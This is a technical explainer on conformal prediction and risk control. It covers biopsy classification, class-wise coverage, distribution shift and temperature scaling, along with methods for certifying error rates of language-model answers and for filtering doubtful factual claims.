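If 90% of biopsies are benign, a system that labels everything "benign" has 90% coverage and misses every cancer. Real systems can have a milder form of this problem. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, applied conformal prediction to photographs of seven kinds of skin lesion. Overall coverage was on target, but it was too high for ordinary moles and too low for every other class, including melanoma.

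Olsson and colleagues avoided this by using class-wise conformal prediction, also called Mondrian conformal prediction. It sets the threshold for "cancer" using only calibration biopsies with cancer, and the threshold for "benign" using only benign ones. The coverage guarantee then holds within each class, so at most a share α of cancers will get a prediction set that omits "cancer", however rare cancer is among the men tested. But each class needs enough calibration cases of its own.

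With two labels, the method amounts to setting two cut-offs on the model's probability of cancer. If the threshold is 0.98 for "cancer" and 0.90 for "benign", a biopsy gets the label "cancer" when its probability of cancer is at least 2% and "benign" when that probability is at most 90%. Biopsies below 2% therefore get only the "benign" label, those above 90% get only the "cancer" label, and the rest get both.

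### Results on the main test set

Olsson and colleagues set the coverage level at 99.9% for each class. The main test set came from the same laboratory and scanners as the training data.

| | Model alone | With conformal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 440 benign biopsies | 4 | 0 |
| Errors on 354 biopsies with cancer | 10 | 1 |
| Correct single labels | 780 | 618 |
| Both labels, for a pathologist to review | – | 175 |

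Conformal prediction made one error in 794 cases, a cancer labelled as benign, whereas the model alone made 14. It flagged 175 biopsies (22%), of which 125 were benign.

The 99.9% figure is doubtful, however. The calibration set had only 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer, and the standard method needs at least 999 of each to avoid giving every biopsy both labels. The study probably avoided this because of how it computed p-values. A label's p-value is the share of cases that fit at least as badly as the new case would with that label, and the prediction set includes the label if its p-value is above α. The standard formula counts the new case itself, so with 366 calibration cases the p-value for cancer is never below 1/367, or 0.27%. Olsson and colleagues describe a proportion that doesn't seem to count the new case, so it can be zero.

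In that case, the system excluded a label only when its score was worse than every calibration score for that class. Under exchangeability, the chance that a new case's true label scores worst is 1 in 472 for benign tissue and 1 in 367 for cancer, so the guaranteed coverage is about 99.8% and 99.7%. The results fit this well. At 1 in 367, we would expect about one miss among 354 cancers, and there was one. (A version that breaks ties at random can achieve 99.9% with fewer cases, but the study doesn't mention using it.)

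Biopsies from the same man tend to be alike, so the calibration biopsies and a biopsy from a new man are not strictly exchangeable. In the extreme case where all of a man's biopsies with the same diagnosis had the same score, each class would have at most 123 distinct cases, and the guaranteed coverage could be at most 1 − 1/124, or 99.2%.

### What the guarantee adds to withholding cases

Comparing one error with 14 is not entirely fair, because the model without conformal prediction was scored on every case. Withholding a random 22% of cases would have reduced the expected number of errors from 14 to about 11. Withholding the least certain 22% would probably have removed most of the errors, since the model ranked biopsies very well, with an AUROC of 0.997 for telling cancer from benign tissue. The study doesn't compare conformal prediction with withholding the least certain cases. Class-wise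 prediction sets are only two cut-offs on the model's probability, so choosing the same cut-offs by another method would give identical results.

Pathologists also make mistakes on the flagged cases. Olsson and colleagues cite an error rate of about 2%, which would add three or four errors across the 175 flagged biopsies. The total would then be four or five, still clearly better than 14, though the true number could be higher because the flagged biopsies are probably harder than average.

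Conformal prediction provides a way to choose the cut-offs with a guarantee for future cases. A hospital can set in advance a limit on the share of cancers that the system will label as benign. A cut-off chosen because it looked good on past cases has no such guarantee, although the hospital could get one by testing the cut-off on fresh labelled data. Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee how many cases the system will answer, or how often those answers will be right.

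### Errors among the single labels

A doctor who reads "benign" on a report can't tell from the system's coverage how often such reports are wrong. Suppose a system with 90% coverage processes 1,000 biopsies. It gives both labels to 500, so those sets must contain the true label. It gives a single label to the other 500, and 100 of those labels are wrong. The sets contain the true label in 900 cases, so coverage is 90%, but 20% of the single labels are wrong.

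Mehrtens and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a system gives both labels to 90% of cases and a wrong single label to the other 10%. It would have 90% coverage, but every single-label answer would be wrong. They list the biopsy study among those that misuse conformal prediction by treating single-label sets as a way to improve accuracy. In their own tests on skin lesions, single labels were right more often than the coverage level required, but they attribute this to the network's ability to rank its answers, not to conformal prediction.

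The error rate among single labels does follow from coverage if we also know how often each kind of set occurs. With two labels, a set containing both is never wrong and an empty set always is. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, use this to show that

error rate among single labels = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single labels,

where ε is the probability that a set misses the true label. In the example with 1,000 biopsies this gives (0.10 − 0) / 0.50 = 20%. A hospital can count the empty and single-label sets without knowing any diagnoses, so it can estimate the error rate before a pathologist has checked the cases.

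However, the formula is correct only with the real value of ε, which varies with the calibration set. If coverage were 87% instead of 90%, the error rate among single labels in the example would be 26%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues note that some earlier papers used the formula without allowing for this. Their version for a fixed calibration set holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

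Zwart recommends fixing the thresholds, then running the system on a separate set of labelled cases and counting how often each prediction set occurs with each true label. The counts give the answer rate and the accepted-error rate, each with an exact binomial confidence interval. The main test set in the biopsy study can serve this purpose. One of its 619 single labels was wrong, an accepted-error rate of 0.16%. The upper limit at 95% confidence is about 0.8%, if we treat the biopsies as independent. A hospital that wants to set a limit on the accepted-error rate in advance needs a method designed for that, such as the one used for question answering.

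### Grading the cancers

The system also graded cancers on a five-step scale, and pathologists often disagree about these grades. Without conformal prediction, the model misgraded 117 of the 354 cancers in the main test set, or 33%. Conformal prediction gave the following results at two coverage levels.

| Chosen coverage | One grade, correct | Several grades, including the correct one | Correct grade missing | Empty set |
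|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 174 (49%) | 72 (20%) | 98 (28%) | 10 (3%) |
| 80% | 132 (37%) | 153 (43%) | 62 (18%) | 7 (2%) |

Adding the last two columns gives miss rates of 31% and 19%, just below the permitted 33% and 20%. At the higher confidence level, the sets contained the correct grade more often but usually included more than one grade.

At 67% coverage, conformal prediction made errors on 28% of lowest-grade cases, compared with 15% for the model alone. A class-wise threshold is set to reach the chosen coverage in every class, even one where the model could do better. Olsson and colleagues then raised the level to 85% for the lowest grade and kept 67% for the rest. Errors on the lowest grade fell to 12%, and total errors fell from 98 to 70. They seem to have made this change after seeing the first results on the same test set, so the improvement may be slightly overstated.

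For most of the data, the "true" grade was one experienced pathologist's opinion, so the guarantee is for agreement with that opinion. The study also compared the sets with the grades that 23 specialists had independently given to 87 biopsies. The sets contained 65% of the individual votes at the 67% confidence level and 83% at the 80% level. Sets with more than one grade typically had two, so the model's uncertainty was similar in size to the disagreement among specialists.

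### Unusual tissue

Olsson and colleagues also tested 179 biopsies with rare kinds of tissue, some benign but similar to cancer and some from uncommon cancers. The model alone made 44 errors, or 25%. Conformal prediction reduced the errors to three, but it flagged 143 biopsies, or 80%. The other 36 got a single label, and three of those labels were wrong. That is an error rate of 8%, about 50 times the rate on ordinary biopsies. Of the 108 benign biopsies, the system flagged 106 and labelled the other two as cancer.

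Coverage was 98.3%, well below the chosen 99.9%. The guarantee didn't apply, because rare tissue was far more common in this set than in the calibration data. Most of the improvement came because the model's probabilities were less extreme on unfamiliar tissue and so fell between the two cut-offs. If the model had been confidently wrong about such tissue, its probabilities would have fallen outside the cut-offs, and no pathologist would have seen those biopsies.

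None of the prediction sets here were empty, although empty sets are sometimes recommended as a warning that a case is unlike anything in the training data. A set is empty only if the probabilities of both labels are below their cut-offs. Because the two probabilities add up to one, this can't happen at very high coverage, where the cut-offs are very low, however strange the tissue is.

### Other scanners and hospitals

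A new scanner can change the colours and sharpness of an image enough to affect a model. Olsson and colleagues tested this with 449 slides scanned on two makes of scanner, so only the images differed. They trained a model on images from one make and tested it on both. The error rates matched the chosen levels on the familiar scanner, but at every level on the other scanner, the sets missed the true label more often than they should have. Coverage also failed on 330 slides from another hospital in Stockholm and on 1,220 from Stavanger in Norway. Stavanger's own pathologists made the diagnoses there, so some of the difference may come from the labels and not the images.

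These failures were fairly easy to detect by comparing results on the new slides with those on the calibration set. A standard statistical test found the difference with about 49 slides for the new scanner, 10 for the other Stockholm hospital and 12 for Stavanger. A hospital could check that many before relying on the system. But someone has to run the test, because the individual prediction sets don't show when the guarantee has stopped applying. Measuring the error rate also requires a diagnosis for each slide.

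A calibration set from the new hospital can restore the guarantee. Mehrtens and colleagues trained networks on tumour images from three medical centres and tested them on two others. Coverage fell below the chosen level but recovered after recalibration on 1,000 images from the new centres. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* describes a similar experiment, with 1,000 outside images for calibration and 1,000 for testing. Coverage was 90.2% for a target of 90% and 94.6% for a target of 95%. The 0.4-point shortfall is well within chance, since samples of this size give a standard deviation of about one point.

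Overall coverage can also fail when only the proportions of tumour and normal images change, as Mehrtens and colleagues found. Class-wise thresholds would protect against this change, because each class has its own guarantee, but not against a new scanner. Other remedies need assumptions about how the data have changed.

### Does temperature scaling help?

With two labels and the simple score used above, applying temperature scaling before conformal prediction does not change the prediction sets, although many researchers have applied it in the hope of improving them. Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps all the scores in the same order, so the same labels pass the threshold. For the model that always reports 95% and is right 84% of the time, correcting its confidence to 84% changes the scores from 0.05 and 0.95 to 0.16 and 0.84, but every set still contains both labels.

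With more labels, the order of the scores can change between images. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, compared three scores on ordinary photographs:

- The simple score is one minus the label's probability. Researchers call the method LAC.
- The cumulative score (APS) adds up the probabilities from the most likely label down to the one being scored. It aims for more even coverage between easy and hard images.
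- The penalized cumulative score (RAPS) adds a penalty for labels far down the list, which keeps the sets smaller.

The table gives their results for a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 with 90% coverage. The class gap is the average distance from 90% coverage, in percentage points, for the 5% of classes that were furthest from it.

| Score | Average labels per set, before → after scaling | Class gap, before → after scaling |
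|---|---|---|
| Simple (LAC) | 1.62 → 1.57 | 13.9 → 12.9 |
| Cumulative (APS) | 5.31 → 9.14 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
| Penalized cumulative (RAPS) | 2.88 → 4.96 | 11.7 → 7.9 |

Overall coverage stayed within 0.1 percentage points of 90% in every case, consistent with the proof. Temperature scaling barely changed the sets for the simple score but made them over 70% larger for the two cumulative scores. About a third of the images got larger sets, so the increase didn't come from a few extreme images. Around half of the images kept sets of the same size, and the rest got slightly smaller ones.

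*Does Confidence Calibration Help Conformal Prediction?* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) independently found the same effect. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 8.8% to 4.1%, but the average size of sets built with the cumulative score grew from 4.9 labels to 7.3. Two other correction methods also enlarged the sets. *LATA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for medical models that combine images and text. Their set sizes rose with temperature for the cumulative scores but varied little for the simple score.

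This happens because a higher temperature moves probability to the many labels that are almost certainly wrong. Suppose a model gives one label 90%, another 6%, and the remaining 98 labels 4% between them. At a temperature of 1.5, the top two labels have 57% and 9%, and the other 98 share 33%. Before scaling, the top two labels were enough to reach a threshold of 95%. Scaling also lowers the threshold, but if it falls only to 80%, the set needs about 39 of the unlikely labels as well.

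Scaling made the sets larger but also made coverage more even between classes, so Dabah and Tirer suggest using the temperature to choose between small sets and even coverage. Xi and colleagues choose the temperature to make the sets small. On ImageNet, this reduced the average cumulative set from 10.9 labels to 3.9 at 90% coverage. The temperature that gives the best probabilities usually doesn't give the smallest sets, so a system that reports both probabilities and sets may need two temperatures.

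Xi and colleagues found that at very low temperatures, the sets grew again and coverage became harder to maintain. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) suggests a reason, based on a test of identifying plants from several photographs of each. When a network is extremely confident, the computer rounds many of its probabilities to exactly 0 or 1, so their scores are tied. At the network's original temperature, a method that took a majority vote over the photographs' sets included nearly every species. Raising the temperature to 20 separated the scores again.

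## Question answering and data extraction: bounding the error rate of accepted answers

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' questions or to copy account numbers from contracts into a database, and can tolerate mistakes in at most 10% of the answers it uses. It can accept answers with confidence above some threshold and pass the rest to staff, but it needs a bound on the error rate among accepted answers. A threshold of 90% doesn't guarantee this bound, because language models are usually overconfident after post-training. Prediction sets with 90% coverage don't guarantee it either, because the misses can all fall among the cases where the set contains a single answer.

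### Bounding an average loss

Coverage counts only hits and misses, but many tasks have partial failures. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to any bounded loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises.

Suppose a system lists every name in a document to which the model gives a probability above some cutoff, and the loss is the share of the true names it misses. Lowering the cutoff can only add names, so it never increases the loss. To keep the expected loss at or below α, we take the highest cutoff for which

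(n × average loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration documents and B is the largest possible loss. The B stands for the new document, whose loss we don't know and therefore assume to be the worst possible. With 1,000 documents, α = 10% and B = 1, the average loss on the calibration documents has to be at most 9.91%.

The proof resembles the one for coverage. If we knew the new document's loss, we could choose a cutoff at which the average loss over all 1,001 documents was at most 10%. Under exchangeability, the new document is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so its expected loss would also be at most 10%. The cutoff we actually choose is at least as strict, and a stricter cutoff never has a higher loss.

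In a test on images of gut polyps, the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that the system missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a target loss of 10%, the average loss on other images was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points across random splits of the data.

### Why the accepted-error rate needs another method

Raising the confidence threshold can increase the error rate among accepted answers. If a system accepts 20 answers and two are wrong, the rate is 10%. If a slightly higher threshold removes five answers, all of them correct, the rate rises to 13%.

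In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, Lin and Dong (2026) rewrite the target for the accepted-error rate as an average loss. For a 10% target, the loss is 0.9 for an accepted wrong answer, −0.1 for an accepted right answer, and 0 for a withheld answer. The accepted-error rate is at most 10% exactly when the average loss is zero or less. But the loss falls when the threshold rises past a wrong answer and increases when it rises past a right one, which violates conformal risk control's requirement that the loss never increase as the threshold rises.

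Without this condition, the guarantee can fail completely. *Conformal Risk Control* includes a proof that the expected loss can then be arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. The paper fixes this by replacing each loss with the highest value it takes at any stricter threshold. In this case, a right answer would count 0 instead of −0.1 and could no longer offset a wrong one. When Lin and Dong tried a version of this, their systems answered fewer than 20% of questions.

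*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability, meaning roughly that one extra case can't change the result much. A one-directional loss ensures stability, but procedures that are stable for other reasons can also have a guarantee on the expected loss.

Like coverage, an expected loss is also an average over calibration sets, and the true error rate at the chosen threshold varies from one set to another, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) points out. The company would probably prefer the promise

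P(accepted-error rate at the chosen threshold ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over the draw of the calibration set. With α = δ = 10%, at least nine in ten calibration sets lead to a threshold with a true error rate of at most 10%, or to no threshold at all.

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gave a method with this kind of guarantee, but the method still requires an error rate that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) removed that requirement by treating each threshold as a hypothesis to test, so its method works for the error rate of accepted answers. Both methods require independent draws from the same distribution, a slightly stronger assumption than the exchangeability that conformal risk control requires.

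### Scanning from strict to lenient

The simplest version of Learn then Test works as follows:

1. List the thresholds from strict to lenient before looking at any labels.
2. At each threshold, count the accepted answers and the mistakes among them, and compute an upper bound on the true error rate that is too low with probability at most δ.
3. Continue as long as the upper bound is at most α, and stop at the first failure.
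4. Use the last threshold that passed. If even the first one failed, answer nothing.

Suppose the company has 1,000 labelled questions and sets α and δ to 10%. (The numbers are invented.)

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 3 (3.0%) | 6.6% | pass |
| 95% | 250 | 12 (4.8%) | 7.0% | pass |
| 90% | 400 | 24 (6.0%) | 7.8% | pass |
| 80% | 550 | 50 (9.1%) | 10.9% | fail, stop |
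| 70% | 700 | 57 (8.1%) | 9.6% | not tested |

At the 90% threshold, the model got 24 of 400 accepted answers wrong. If the true error rate were 10%, we would expect 40 mistakes, and the chance of 24 or fewer would be only about 0.3%. To find the exact binomial upper bound, we lower the assumed rate until that chance rises to 10%, which happens at 7.8%.

The company therefore uses the 90% threshold and answers 40% of questions. It can't skip ahead to the 70% threshold, even though that one would have passed. The guarantee for the 90% threshold is only that the error rate is at most 10%. The tighter bound of 7.8% would hold if the company had fixed the threshold in advance, but it chose the threshold after seeing the results.

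Testing many thresholds normally creates many chances of a false pass. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds, so with 100 thresholds each test would have to meet a level of 0.1% instead of 10%. The ordered scan doesn't need this correction. It can end on a threshold whose true error rate is above the target only if it passes the first such threshold on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. This bound holds whether the error rate rises or falls further down the list.

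The order in which thresholds are tested affects how useful the result is. If the scan starts at the strictest threshold and that threshold accepts only a handful of answers, the upper bound on its error rate will be high and the scan will stop at once. In its experiments with image classifiers, *Learn then Test* dropped every threshold that accepted fewer than 25 cases. One can also start the scan at several points and divide δ among them.

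### Hoeffding, Bernstein and betting bounds

The exact binomial calculation works only if each answer is either right or wrong. Data extraction often has partial losses, for example when a model finds four of the five names in a sentence, and these need a different upper bound. Kotte (2026) compared three such bounds in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*

Two of the bounds work like those for credit scores. Hoeffding's bound allows for the most variable losses possible. The empirical Bernstein bound has a smaller margin when the losses vary little, but it also includes an extra term that is large for small samples.

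In the betting bound, a gambler starts with 1 and bets, before seeing each answer, that the error rate is below the target. For a target of 10% and a stake of 0.4, a right answer multiplies the gambler's money by 1.04 and a wrong one by 0.64. If the true error rate is 10% or more, the bets are at best fair, so the chance of ever reaching 10 is at most one in ten. After 376 right answers and 24 wrong ones, the gambler has about 57, so the threshold passes. Kotte's version adjusts the stake to the results so far, up to a maximum of 0.5, and requires the money to reach 10 under each of 22 orderings of the answers.

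The table applies Kotte's formulas and the exact calculation to the 90% threshold above. The last column gives the number of accepted answers that would be enough to certify a 10% error rate if all were correct.

| Method | Upper bound for 24 wrong in 400 | Error-free answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | 7.8% | 22 |
| Betting | below 10% | 49 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 10.7% | 71 |
| Hoeffding | 12.1% | 150 |

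Bates and colleagues recommend the exact binomial bound when each answer is scored only as right or wrong, and a betting bound for other losses with an upper limit.

### Few systems could be certified

Kotte tested six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The eight datasets covered finding names in text, answering factual questions, answering multiple-choice questions and extracting data into a structured format called JSON. For names and JSON, the error rate is an average loss that counts both wrong and missing items. Average confidence ranged from 74 to 97%, while error rates ranged from 3% on JSON extraction to 80% on one set of factual questions. (Despite the paper's title, it bounds the true rate with high probability, as Learn then Test does, and not the expected loss.)

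Kotte tried to certify 179 combinations of model, dataset and confidence score, with up to six scores per model, at four target error rates between 5 and 20%. Of the resulting 716 configurations, Hoeffding's bound certified 51, Bernstein's 72 and the betting bound 80 (11%), all with δ = 10%.

In the main experiment, no certified threshold exceeded its target on the test data, and in five random splits only one of the betting bound's 409 certified thresholds did. But most of the certified thresholds were for an easy task. The betting bound certified 80 configurations, and 72 of them were among the 88 with the least variable losses, which were presumably nearly all JSON extraction. It certified only eight of the other 628.

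More configurations passed at looser targets. The table gives the share of configurations certified by the best of the three bounds.

| Task | Average error rate | Certified at a 30% target | Certified at a 40% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names in text | 46% | 16% | 28% |
| Factual questions | 62% | 8% | 13% |
| Multiple choice | 42% | 11% | 19% |
| JSON extraction | 3% | nearly all | nearly all |

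At these targets, Hoeffding's bound overtook Bernstein's. At 30%, it certified 42 of the 179 combinations, compared with 41 for betting and 35 for Bernstein. The newly certified tasks have highly variable losses, so Bernstein's extra term loosens the bound more than its variance adjustment tightens it.

Kotte's procedure may have made the counts lower than necessary. The scan began at the strictest threshold that accepted at least 20 answers. If that threshold accepted exactly 20, none of the three bounds could meet a target of 20% or below, even if every answer was correct, so the scan would have stopped immediately. The study also didn't use the exact binomial bound for questions with right or wrong answers. A tighter bound that Kotte tried as a check certified 479 configurations, apparently over the same five splits. Six of those (about 1.3%) exceeded their targets on the test data, far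 below the permitted 10%.

The choice of model matters more than the choice of bound. Average error rates fell from 49% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 36% for the 14-billion version. On news text, the 72-billion version could be certified at a 30% error target without withholding any answers. All six models are much weaker than the best current ones, which would presumably meet stricter targets.

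### The smallest share a system must withhold

If a model's overall error rate is above the target, it has to withhold some answers, and a short calculation gives the minimum. Let μ be the overall error rate and p the share of questions the system answers. The answered questions contribute at most αp to the overall error rate. The withheld ones contribute at most 1 − p, which happens if every withheld answer was wrong. So

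μ ≤ αp + (1 − p),

and rearranging gives

share withheld = 1 − p ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

On the news text, the 72-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 24%. To meet a 10% target, it must withhold at least (0.24 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 15.6%, of its answers. For example, if 240 of 1,000 right-or-wrong answers are wrong and the system withholds 156 of the wrong ones, 84 of the remaining 844 are wrong, which is just under 10%. The 3-billion-parameter model, with an error rate of 42%, must withhold at least 35.6%. If the largest possible loss is below 1, it replaces the 1 in the denominator, and the minimum is higher.

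No choice of bound or amount of calibration data can get below this minimum. A company can therefore start by estimating μ on some labelled questions to find out whether its target is realistic.

A system can withhold as few answers as the formula allows only if its confidence score ranks every wrong answer below every right one, which real scores don't do. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model with a 25% error rate had to reach 5%. The formula gives a minimum of 21% of answers withheld, but at an AUROC of 0.71 the model had to withhold about 62%. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the error rate is the same at every threshold, so the system can't answer anything and still meet a target below its overall error rate.

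The minimum share of answers a system must withhold only partly explains the low number of certified configurations, though Kotte presents it as the explanation. A system can satisfy the formula by withholding enough answers. At a 10% target, the minimum averages 40% for names in text and 58% for factual questions, so a system could still answer many of them. Few configurations were certified probably in large part because the scores are poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Outside JSON extraction, scores based on token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.62, hardly better than chance. Agreement between repeated samples did better, with AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.82. Combining several scores raised the AUROC by only 0.004 on average and never certified a configuration that no single score could.

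### Certifying a stated confidence

Often the only confidence available is the number a model writes next to its answer. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested whether such numbers can support a guarantee, using 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge covers school science, and TruthfulQA is built around common misconceptions. Each of the 22 combinations of model and test had 200 calibration questions. Shen used the exact binomial bound, with δ set to 5% divided by the number of thresholds.

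At a target of 20%, three of the 22 combinations got a certified threshold.

| Model | Test | Answer rate | Accepted-error rate on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | School science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | School science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Misconceptions | 43.6% | 14.2% |

No model got a certificate at a target of 10%. The best one, Qwen2.5 14B, got only 8.2% of the science questions wrong, and it missed out mainly because 200 calibration questions are too few to show that such a rate is below 10%. By a rough calculation, that would take about 2,000 questions with around 20 thresholds and a Bonferroni correction, or about 700 with the ordered scan. Chance also matters with so few questions. Gemma 3 12B was slightly more accurate than Qwen2.5 7B on the science test but got no certificate even at 20%, presumably because it happened to make a few more mistakes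 on its 200 calibration questions.

For most of the other models, the problem was the stated confidence itself. Its median was between 80 and 100% in all 22 combinations, whether the model was right 90% of the time or 25%. The models used only about 20 different confidence values on average.

Crowded confidence values limit any threshold, because it has to accept or reject all the answers that share a value. In the invented example at the start, 600 of 1,000 answers had a confidence of 95%, and 16% of those were wrong. The strictest useful threshold accepts all 600, so no threshold can bring the error rate below 16%. Accepting a random half of them would leave the error rate unchanged. Some corrections make the crowding worse. Isotonic regression, the step function used on credit scores, reduced Shen's 20 or so values to about five.

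Recalibration can't solve this. As the invented example showed, a correction that keeps the answers in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged. Shen proves that such a correction also leaves the same combinations of answer rate and accepted-error rate achievable, because every threshold on the new scale accepts the same answers as some threshold on the old one.

Gemma 3 1B, for example, had an accuracy of 25.5% and an ECE of 0.69 on the science test. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 0.26, since no temperature can turn a stated confidence above 50% into one below it. Platt scaling, which can also shift the whole scale, reduced it to 0.03. This made the model well calibrated by ECE, but its AUROC was still 0.52, and it got no certified threshold. Calibration data can correct the scale of a model's confidence, so that answers given 25% confidence are right about 25% of the time,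 but a better ranking requires a better model or a different confidence score.

The certificates also apply only to the test they came from. Every model Shen tried missed the 20% target when it reused the science test's thresholds on the misconceptions test.

### Giving up some of the guarantee

High-probability bounds make a system withhold answers that it could safely have given. Lin and Dong's method accepts more answers in exchange for a weaker guarantee. For each threshold, it finds the highest average of the loss described earlier at that threshold or any stricter one, then adds a small correction. The guarantee is only asymptotic, meaning that the expected loss meets the target as the calibration set grows without limit, and it does not apply to any given calibration set.

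They set a target of 15% and repeated the test on 100 random splits of the data. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, with δ = 5% for the two bounds.

| How the threshold was set | Answer rate | Accepted-error rate | Splits above 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most lenient with an observed rate of at most 15% | 56% | 16.6% | 67% |
| Lin and Dong's method | 43% | 14.5% | 14% |
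| Exact binomial bound | 35% | 12.6% | 3% |
| Hoeffding's bound | 30% | 11.1% | 1% |

The top row gives results without correction. The most lenient threshold that meets the target on the calibration questions tends to do so partly by chance. Across both datasets and both models in the study, uncorrected thresholds exceeded the target error rate in 61 to 93% of splits.

At least one of two error figures the study reports for its other dataset, of medical exam questions, must be wrong. When Llama answered the half of the questions with the most confident answers, its mistakes amounted to 9.6% of all questions. When it answered 55%, they amounted to only 7.7%. The larger group should contain the smaller one, so it can't have fewer mistakes.

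Some systems offer no guarantee. In *Do I Need the Cloud?*, Younesi (2026) describes a small model that hands the steps it is likely to get wrong to a larger one. Younesi sets the thresholds for handing over a step on validation data and acknowledges that they carry no finite-sample guarantee. On 100 tasks with several steps each, handing over 30% of the steps raised the success rate from 48% to 69%. Handing over a random 30% raised it to 60%, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Such thresholds may be good enough for saving money, but they don't bound the error rate of the steps the small model keeps.

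### Rare errors

Confirming that a model meets a strict error target takes a lot of data, even when the model makes no mistakes. If the true error rate is r, the chance of n independent answers without a mistake is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the upper bound at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n for large n. After 300 answers without a mistake, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%.

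| Error rate to rule out | Answers needed with no mistakes | Answers needed with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 4.7 million |

Only accepted answers count towards these totals. A system that answers 40% of questions would need 7.5 million questions to produce three million accepted answers. Someone also has to check every answer, and if the checkers miss mistakes, the bound covers only the mistakes they can find.

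Bates and colleagues suggest that keeping the upper bound within about a tenth of the true rate takes about 1,000 calibration cases for a target of 10%, a few thousand for 1%, and about 10,000 for 0.1%. These numbers are too low for answers that are simply right or wrong. Ten mistakes in 10,000 cases is an observed rate of 0.1%, but the upper bound at 90% confidence is 0.15%, which is 50% higher. The suggestion fits much better for partial losses that vary little from case to case.

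The 3/n limit comes from the data, so a better bound would not remove it. Models with error rates of one in a million and one in 10,000 will both usually get 300 questions right, and no method can distinguish them using those results alone. Claiming that errors are rarer than the tests can show requires assumptions about how the model works or which questions it will be given.

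## Factual claims in long answers: removing doubtful claims and protecting subgroups

Accepting or withholding an entire answer works poorly when the answer is long, because long answers usually mix true and false claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and mistakes are independent, an answer with ten claims is entirely correct only about 60% of the time. Withholding the other 40% of answers would discard many true claims. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead delete the doubtful claims and guarantee, with a chosen probability, that all the remaining claims are correct.

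### Choosing which claims to delete

The method has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. Each claim gets a score for how likely it is to be true. The score that worked best counts how many of five fresh answers to the same question support the claim.
3. The system keeps only the claims with scores above a threshold.
4. A language model joins the remaining claims into a new text.

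Here is an invented answer about an invented botanist.

| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Holm was a Norwegian botanist | 0.96 | yes |
| She was born in 1871 | 0.88 | yes |
| She taught in Bergen | 0.74 | yes |
| She won a royal medal | 0.61 | no |
| She wrote a book about mosses | 0.52 | yes |

The highest-scoring false claim has a score of 0.61, so any threshold of 0.61 or higher leaves only true claims. The answer's lowest safe threshold is therefore 0.61. An answer with no false claims has a lowest safe threshold of zero.

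To choose one threshold for all answers, we find the lowest safe threshold for each calibration answer and take the conformal quantile of these thresholds, as we did for the biopsies. With 99 calibration answers and a 90% target, that is the 90th smallest threshold. If this threshold is 0.80, the system keeps only the first two claims of a new answer with the scores above, deleting the false claim about the medal but also two true ones.

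A filtered answer is entirely correct whenever its lowest safe threshold is at most 0.80. By the same rank argument as for the biopsies, this happens with probability at least 90%. The guarantee holds even with a poor score, but the filter then removes far more true claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They took 50 questions from each of three collections and checked every claim themselves, counting unverifiable claims as false. The table gives approximate results for one target per collection.

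| Task | Entirely correct before | Entirely correct after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25–30% | 80% | half |
| Questions typed into Google | 78% | 93% | a quarter |
| Maths problems | 75% | 90% | a tenth |

Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share of correct answers was close to the target on average, but its standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points. This spread is expected with only 25 answers for calibration and 25 for testing, because sampling alone gives a standard deviation of about 7 points at a 90% target and 11 at an 80% target.

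### How 90% overall can mean 70% on rare topics

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average across all questions. A filter that uses one threshold for every question can therefore do much worse on some topics than on others.

| Topic | Answers | Entirely correct after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 740 | 718 (97%) |
| Rare | 260 | 182 (70%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) |

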